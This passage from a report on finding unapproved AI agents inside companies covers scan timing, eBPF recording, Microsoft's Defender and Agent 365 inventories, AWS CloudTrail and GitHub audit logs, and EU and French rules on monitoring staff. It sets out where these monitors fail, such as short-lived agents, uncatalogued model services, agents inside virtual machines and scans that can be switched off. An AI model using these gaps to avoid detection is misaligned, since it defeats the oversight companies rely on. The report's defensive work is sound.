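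Repeated scans help detect the intermittent agent. If it works for eight hours and the scans are independent, the chance that at least one of eight scans finds it is 1 − 0.625⁸, or 98 percent. If it is active for only a quarter of that time, the chance falls to just over half.

When an agent keeps one connection to OpenAI open, only the first scan after the agent starts can identify the service, so scanning again that day doesn't help unless another program looks up the same name later. If the agent opens one such connection on each of 20 working days, the chance of identifying the service at least once is at most 1 − (59/60)²⁰, or 29 percent. With a DNS answer that lasts five minutes, that maximum rises to 82 percent.

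The scan after login can help detect agents that start automatically. After two minutes, a DNS answer that lasts five minutes may still be in the cache, but an answer from OpenAI, which lasts one minute, will have expired.

A company could also scan more often. One scan takes 154 milliseconds and uses about 0.4 seconds of processor time, so a scan every minute would use about ten minutes of processor time a day. Scanning that often would catch most agents with five-minute DNS answers. It would still miss many agents that run for five seconds, since only about one in twelve of them would be running during a scan.

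### Which misses continuous recording could repair

An eBPF monitor records events as they happen, so a rule can combine evidence from different moments. For example, the monitor can store the DNS answer that links a name to an address, the connection a process makes to that address, and the shell that the same process starts ten minutes later.

Canale and Soulis suggest the same approach for Windows, using Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that can log process starts, connections and DNS lookups. They did not test it, so their experiment doesn't show how many agents it would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

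Samples taken at regular intervals missed short-lived processes, so Hong's study also recorded kernel events continuously with bpftrace, a tool for writing small eBPF programs. One of the frameworks, SWE-agent, started about 725 processes in a typical run. Across the frameworks, the median `grep` command finished in 2.9 milliseconds, so even a scan every second would miss most commands that short.

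Continuous recording would repair some of Agent Detector's misses but not others:

| Reason for the miss | Would continuous eBPF recording help? |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped before the scan | Yes, if the monitor was already running |
| The connection and the shell were not open together | Yes, because the monitor can link both to one process |
| The DNS answer expired | Yes, if the monitor recorded the lookup |
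| The parent process stopped before the scan | Yes, because the process record identifies the parent |
| The agent's tools start no shell | Partly, because the monitor can record files and connections |
| The model service is not in the catalogue | No |
| The agent runs in a virtual machine | Only with a monitor inside that machine |
| A fixed job calls a model and runs commands | No |

The DNS fix works only if the monitor is already recording lookups when the agent makes one, and the monitor could still miss an encrypted lookup.

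Canale and Soulis confirmed three of these misses in separate tests. Agent Detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. With administrator rights, the tool could read the Windows execution history, but this showed only that `python.exe` had run. A continuous monitor would have recorded the script's name, its connections and any commands it started.

In another test, the agent used a service that was not in the catalogue, and no setting showed that the service provided a model. The behavioural rules flagged this agent, but they would also flag its twin. Recording every connection would not identify the service either, but it would let the security team search old records if they later learned what the service was.

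The third agent ran inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, which uses a virtual machine to run Linux programs on Windows. The Windows lists of processes and connections showed neither the agent nor its traffic.

Continuous recording also doesn't replace a scan of files and settings. On the test laptop, Agent Detector found the coding agent OpenCode, which was installed but not running. An event monitor would have no record of OpenCode until someone started it.

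## Agents with no local code or process: Microsoft's inventories and cloud audit logs

A company that scanned all its code and monitored all its machines would still miss agents that run on somebody else's computers. An HR manager can build one on a web page by typing instructions and choosing tools from a menu. That agent has no source code in the company's repositories and no process on the company's machines. Canale and Soulis left cloud agents out of their study because these agents leave no trace on a laptop.

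The services that run the agents do keep records of them. Suppose a company has four:

| Agent | How it came about | Record that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about leave | An HR manager built it in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool | Copilot Studio's list of agents |
| Checks invoices | A developer set it up in Amazon's Bedrock service | Bedrock's list of agents, and Amazon's audit log |
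| Sorts customer cases | An administrator switched on Agentforce, the agent feature of Salesforce | Salesforce's event log |
| Fixes bugs | A developer gave a task to GitHub's cloud agent | GitHub's audit log |

A repository scan can find the bug-fixing agent once it commits something. The other three may leave nothing in the company's code.

Microsoft is a useful case because it makes an operating system, a security product for company machines and a tool for building agents. In May 2026 it released Agent 365, which Microsoft (2026) presents as a single place to observe and control agents, including those from its partners. Agent 365 draws on several inventories, each covering different agents.

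### Named agents on managed laptops

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint is security software that companies install on their machines. Its local agent discovery, still in preview, looks for products that Microsoft lists by name:

| Kind | Products |
|---|---|
| Command-line agents | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenCode, Antigravity |
| Desktop applications | ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Ollama, Poe |
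| Code editors | Cursor, Antigravity, Windsurf |
| Visual Studio Code extensions | Claude Code, Cline, Codex, Gemini Code Assist, GitHub Copilot, Roo Code |
| OpenClaw and similar agents | OpenClaw, Clawpilot, Nanobot |

Defender counts each combination of a user, a device and an agent type as one agent. If a developer uses Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory has one entry. If the same developer also uses it on a second laptop, there are two.

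Discovery starts automatically on any machine that meets Microsoft's requirements. The machine must run a supported version of Windows with Defender's antivirus in active mode, and the company needs a Plan 2 licence and an account in Microsoft's commercial cloud. The documentation covers only Windows, but a post on Microsoft's community site also mentions macOS.

Each entry lists the agent's version, process, user and device, and the dates when Defender first detected it and last updated the entry. It can also list the agent's MCP servers and whether the agent acts without asking for approval. Local discovery doesn't raise alerts or block anything, but a separate Defender feature monitors the agent's loop and can block malicious instructions.

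Microsoft publishes database queries that trace a path from an agent to its device, then to a user, and then to the sensitive files or servers that user can reach. These paths show what the agent could reach with the user's rights, but not what it has opened. The query that links agents to users returns everyone with credentials on the device, so on a shared workstation the results could include people who have never used the agent.

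The Microsoft 365 admin center, where administrators manage users and licences, has a page called Shadow AI. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed seven products there: OpenClaw, ZeroClaw, OpenCode and the desktop applications for ChatGPT, Claude, Ollama and Poe. The page counts the users and devices for each product. If the company routes its traffic through Microsoft's Global Secure Access service, the page also shows how many domains the agent contacted and how much data it sent and received.

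This page lets an administrator block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows machines that the company manages with Intune, Microsoft's device management service. The page is in preview, and it requires a Microsoft 365 E5 licence and Defender already running on the machines.

The two inventories can differ considerably for the same laptop. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are on Defender's list but not on the Shadow AI page, so an administrator who checks only that page could miss three of the best-known coding agents. Both lists include Ollama, which runs models for other programs and is not an agent by the definition used here. The Shadow AI page is also organised around known products, so it may show Claude Desktop even if the company has approved it.

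Neither list has an entry for home-made scripts. Canale and Soulis write that, to their knowledge, the vendors' documentation describes no way to find agents that are not part of a product. New products are also missing until somebody adds them. OpenClaw, for example, appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed their own catalogue.

### Low-code agents in the vendor's own records

The HR manager's agent is much easier to find because Copilot Studio has to store an agent's definition to run it. Microsoft can therefore read a list of agents instead of inferring them from connections and shells. In *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, Microsoft says it can detect all custom Copilot Studio agents in a tenant, a company's own area within Microsoft's cloud. That claim is believable, though it would not be for agents on laptops. The company needs either an Agent 365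 licence or licences for both Copilot Studio and Defender for Cloud Apps, and has to opt in to preview features.

Defender can show these agents beside local ones. Its inventory also covers agents from Microsoft Foundry, a service for developers, and from Amazon's and Google's clouds. In an older version of its documentation, Microsoft told customers that after joining Agent 365 they could discover "all of the AI agents in your organization". Microsoft now says they can discover all the agents that Agent 365 manages, which is a much narrower and more accurate claim.

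The security company Palo Alto Networks takes a similar approach with its product Prisma AIRS. A customer connects an Amazon or Microsoft cloud account and grants permission to read it. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Discovery*, the product then uses the cloud provider's programming interface to collect each agent's name, description, model, knowledge sources and tools. For the invoice agent, this would give a company much of the information that AgentFlow extracts from source code.

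Prisma AIRS can also read logs of an Amazon agent's calls to models, tools and other agents. For Microsoft agents, it reads only the configuration, and only from the newer type of Foundry project. It counts each saved version of an Amazon agent as a separate item, so an invoice agent with five versions becomes five items. A Microsoft agent has no versions and counts once. Adding the Prisma AIRS total to Defender's count of users, devices and agent types would produce a number with no clear meaning.

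### Comparing findings with a register

An inventory becomes more useful when the company can compare it with a register of the agents it has approved. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit does this. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to control agents while they run, but it has a discovery package with three scanners:

- The process scanner compares the commands of running programs with patterns for 11 frameworks and related tools, including LangChain, CrewAI and MCP servers.
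- The configuration scanner searches chosen folders for files such as `crewai.yaml` and `mcp.json`, and for container files that mention agent frameworks.
- The GitHub scanner looks for the same kinds of file in a company's repositories, and for agent frameworks in their dependency lists.

If a CrewAI program is running from a folder that contains `crewai.yaml`, two scanners find it, but the inventory should count it once. According to Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Discovery*, each scanner selects some stable details of the agent, called merge keys, and hashes them to get a fingerprint. Findings with the same fingerprint become one agent, which keeps the evidence from both scanners and the higher confidence score.

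As with AgentDiscover Scanner, the program would appear twice if a match failed. Microsoft's documentation doesn't list the keys each scanner uses, so a company should test the merging on a few agents it already knows about.

The toolkit then looks for each agent in the register and reports those without a match as shadow agents. The example register in Microsoft's *Tutorial 29 — Agent Discovery* has three entries, two with a decentralised identifier, a digital identity that the toolkit can issue, and one with a fingerprint. A name alone may therefore not be enough to match an agent. The approved ticket agent could be reported as a shadow agent if its entry lacks an identifier that the scanner can also find.

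The toolkit also gives each shadow agent a risk score out of 100. These examples use the tutorial's points for agents found within the past week:

| Finding | Points | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered CrewAI agent with no owner or digital identity | 20 + 20 + 30 + 15 for its type = 85 | Critical |
| Unregistered MCP server with no owner or digital identity | 20 + 20 + 30 + 10 for its type = 80 | Critical |
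| Unregistered LlamaIndex agent with no owner or digital identity | 20 + 20 + 30 = 70 | High |
| The same CrewAI agent after the company has registered it and added an owner and identity | 15 | Low |

The score mostly measures missing paperwork, so the CrewAI agent falls from critical to low while keeping all its tools. Like DefendAI's risk levels, the scores are a poor guide to the harm an agent could do, but they can help a team decide which agent's owner to look for first.

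The case for the package also relies on a doubtful statistic. According to the tutorial, 68 percent of enterprises have agents outside IT's view, but the package's page gives 68 percent as the share of employees who use unapproved AI tools. Neither page cites a source.

None of the three scanners reads a list of agents from Copilot Studio, Bedrock or Salesforce, but the toolkit accepts additions, so a company can write a scanner that does. Hosted agents would probably be easier to match with a register than local ones, because the platform already gives each agent an identifier. It would also be worth checking the register for approved agents that no scanner finds, since these have either stopped or are running somewhere the company isn't looking.

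### One Bedrock call in Amazon's audit log

A list of configurations does not show who uses an agent, or reveal a program that calls a cloud model without being on the list. Audit logs can help with both. CloudTrail is the service that records activity in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* includes a full example of a model call, with these fields among others:

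| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 30 May 2026, 14:32:11 UTC | When the call happened |
| `eventName` | `CreateInference` | A program requested a model's output |
| `userIdentity` | `userxyz`, in account 111122223333 | Whose credentials the program used |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 192.0.2.0 | Where the call came from |
| `userAgent` | `OpenAI/Python 1.50.0` | The client software |
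| `model` | `anthropic.claude-opus-4-7` | The model |
| `metadata` | `team: platform` | A label that the caller added |

A connection monitor on the calling machine might have recorded only a Python process and a changing Amazon address. CloudTrail records the model and the account. In this example, the program used OpenAI's library to call an Anthropic model, so inferring the model's maker from the library would have given the wrong answer.

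The record doesn't show that the caller was an agent, since it contains no prompt, tool list or shell command. The program itself supplies the text identifying its client software, which DefendAI calls "honest framework attribution", but a developer can change that text. If several programs share one set of credentials, the log may not distinguish them, and the team has to match times and addresses with records from its own machines.

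Some AWS records include counts of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. When a model streams its reply through the older `bedrock-runtime` endpoint, CloudTrail adds a second record with these counts after the reply ends. The example in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* has 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens. The second record has the same event name as the call, so a team that includes both will count the call twice. An agent that resends its growing history would produce a series of calls with rising input counts. A long chat would too, so rising counts are only a reason to look more closely.

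Which calls appear at all depends on the address and the type of call:

| Call | Does CloudTrail log it by default? |
|---|---|
| A model call through `bedrock-runtime`, such as `InvokeModel` or `Converse` | Yes |
| A model call through `bedrock-mantle`, as in the example | No |
| `CreateAgent`, which creates a hosted agent | Yes |
| `InvokeAgent`, which sends a request to a hosted agent | No |

With the default settings, the company could learn that somebody created the invoice agent, but it would have no record of the requests people send to it or of the example call. An administrator has to switch on those records and pay for them. Existing searches may also need changes, because `bedrock-mantle` uses a different source name from `bedrock-runtime`.

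The default history also keeps only 90 days of events for each AWS region, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, so the record of an older agent's creation is gone unless the company set up longer storage. DefendAI's scanner uses this history in its basic mode and would have the same gaps.

AWS also has a gateway through which hosted agents can reach MCP tools. AWS's *Understanding gateway CloudTrail log entries* shows that CloudTrail can record these tool calls. AWS removes the contents of requests and replies, so a security team can see that a program called the gateway but not what it asked a tool to do.

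### GitHub marks the agent itself

GitHub's audit log comes closer to identifying an agent. In GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the example values for one event would read:

```
action:            pull_request.create
actor_is_agent:    true
agent_session_id:  012345a6-b7c8-9012-de3f-45gh678i9012
user:              octocat
```

An agent started by the user `octocat` created a pull request, and the session number links that event to the rest of the agent's work. GitHub sets the agent field itself, so the field is much stronger evidence than a trailer that anybody can type into a commit message. Enterprise owners can search the past 180 days of these events with the filter `actor:Copilot`.

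The filter finds GitHub's own agent. Strac's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) points out that if Claude Code pushes a change from a laptop using the developer's login, GitHub records the developer. An agent may therefore have written the code even when the log shows no agent event.

GitHub can also send prompts, replies and tool calls to a company's own log system, using a feature announced in *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). The feature covers sessions in several code editors and in GitHub's cloud, but it is available only for certain kinds of enterprise account. GitHub cuts long messages to fit a limit of 1 MB per record. The four fields above are usually enough for discovery, and storing whole conversations creates the same risk of leaking secrets as AgentSight's captures.

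### Accounts that nobody connected

An inventory of hosted agents covers only the accounts that somebody has connected to it. If the sales department has its own AWS account, the invoice agent in it will not appear in a search of the main one. The search can then seem to show that there are no agents when it has only missed an account. Strac's agent discovery product sensibly reports that a source is not configured, rather than reporting zero agents, when a customer's edition of Salesforce lacks the necessary event log.

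Where the log exists, Salesforce labels Agentforce activity with ID numbers for the bot and its session, according to Strac. But some agents work in a browser where a person has already logged in. If such an agent exports a customer list from Alice's Salesforce tab, Salesforce correctly records that Alice's account exported it. Finding the agent requires evidence from Alice's computer, such as which program was controlling the browser.

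Inventories can miss agents that exist only briefly. Strac refreshes its inventory every 6 to 24 hours, or on demand. An agent created at a random time and deleted two hours later has a one in three chance of appearing in an inventory that refreshes every six hours, and a one in twelve chance if it refreshes daily. An audit log is better for finding such agents because it keeps the record of their creation after they are deleted. Audit logs can also be faster. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes, without a guarantee.

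Agents run from personal accounts are the hardest to find. An employee might pay for an agent service privately, upload a spreadsheet from home and let the agent work on it in the vendor's cloud. The company has no administrator rights over that account, so neither its inventories nor its audit logs will include the agent. If the employee uses a company laptop, Defender may find the vendor's application, and a proxy may log visits to the vendor's website.

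The agent is also easier to find when it needs company data. In Google Workspace, an employee can let an outside service read files or email without sharing a password. Google keeps a list of these permissions for each user, and an administrator can search it for services such as Claude and ChatGPT. The administrator can then ask the employee about the service or withdraw the permission. A permission doesn't prove that an agent is running, since the same application may serve both an ordinary chat and an agent.

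### Should employees know that a scan found them?

In guidance that Canale and Soulis quote, Microsoft tells administrators that when they enable local discovery, "end users are not notified or affected". Agent Detector, by contrast, shows users a notice that they have to acknowledge, and records which version of the company's policy the notice contained.

Canale and Soulis argue that most people with unapproved agents mean no harm. They may not know that a policy exists, and a notice can explain it, list the approved alternatives and name a contact. If the company discovers agents silently, employees learn nothing that would help them comply, and the company cannot show later that it informed them. Canale and Soulis also warn that blocking agents too early pushes people towards personal devices, where the company sees even less. This warning doesn't apply to silent discovery, which doesn't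 block anything.

Not notifying employees has practical advantages. A false alarm takes a security analyst a few minutes to check, but a false notice interrupts an employee and makes the next notice easier to ignore. Agent Detector repeats its notice at every scan, even for approved tools, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this may wear people out. A notice also warns anyone deliberately hiding an agent, who could then switch off the scan if they have administrator rights on the laptop.

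The choice between a silent scan and an automatic notice depends partly on what happens after the scan. If a member of the security team writes to the employee the next day, the employee gets the same information, and a person has checked the finding first. With thousands of laptops, the team may never do this, and then an automatic notice is better than a list nobody acts on. Canale and Soulis themselves recommend starting with a silent phase to measure false alarms and complete the list of approved tools. They argue for the notice but have not measured whether it changes what people do.

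An employer can also tell all its staff in advance that it scans for AI agents, then run the scans without showing a message for each finding. In Europe, the law requires some form of advance notice.

### What European and French law require

Software that reports which tools an employee uses is a form of monitoring, even if its purpose is security. Canale and Soulis set out the main duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and under the French Labour Code:

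| Rule | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | Collect only the personal data that the purpose requires |
| GDPR, Article 6 | Have a legal basis, typically a legitimate interest in securing its systems |
| GDPR, Article 13 | Inform employees when it collects their data |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Assess the effects on employees if the processing is likely to create a high risk for them |
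| Labour Code, L1121-1 | Justify any restriction of employees' rights by the nature of the work, and keep it proportionate |
| Labour Code, L1222-4 | Tell employees about a monitoring device before it collects information about them |
| Labour Code, L2312-38 | With 50 or more employees, inform and consult the works council before introducing monitoring |

On this reading, a company in France may run discovery without pop-up messages but not in secret, even during the silent trial phase. Public authorities need a different legal basis, because they cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks.

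Clicking on a notice does not replace these steps. Employees can rarely refuse an employer freely, so the law seldom accepts their consent as a basis for monitoring. In Agent Detector, the click records only that the person received the information.

The amount of data matters as much as the notice. Canale and Soulis collect tool names and no prompts, but they point out that an hourly record of active tools gradually becomes a timeline of somebody's working day. A company should therefore decide in advance how long it keeps the records and who may search them. Removing names from a report is not enough if each laptop belongs to one person. Canale and Soulis advise companies that scan every laptop every hour to assume they need the formal assessment under Article 35.

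They also cite the French data protection authority, which generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work. By that standard, some of the tools above are easier to justify than others. A list of Copilot Studio agents describes the agents and names their owners. The Shadow AI page adds recent activity and traffic, and GitHub's session stream adds everything an employee typed to the agent. A company that only wants to know which agents exist would struggle to explain why it needs the prompts.
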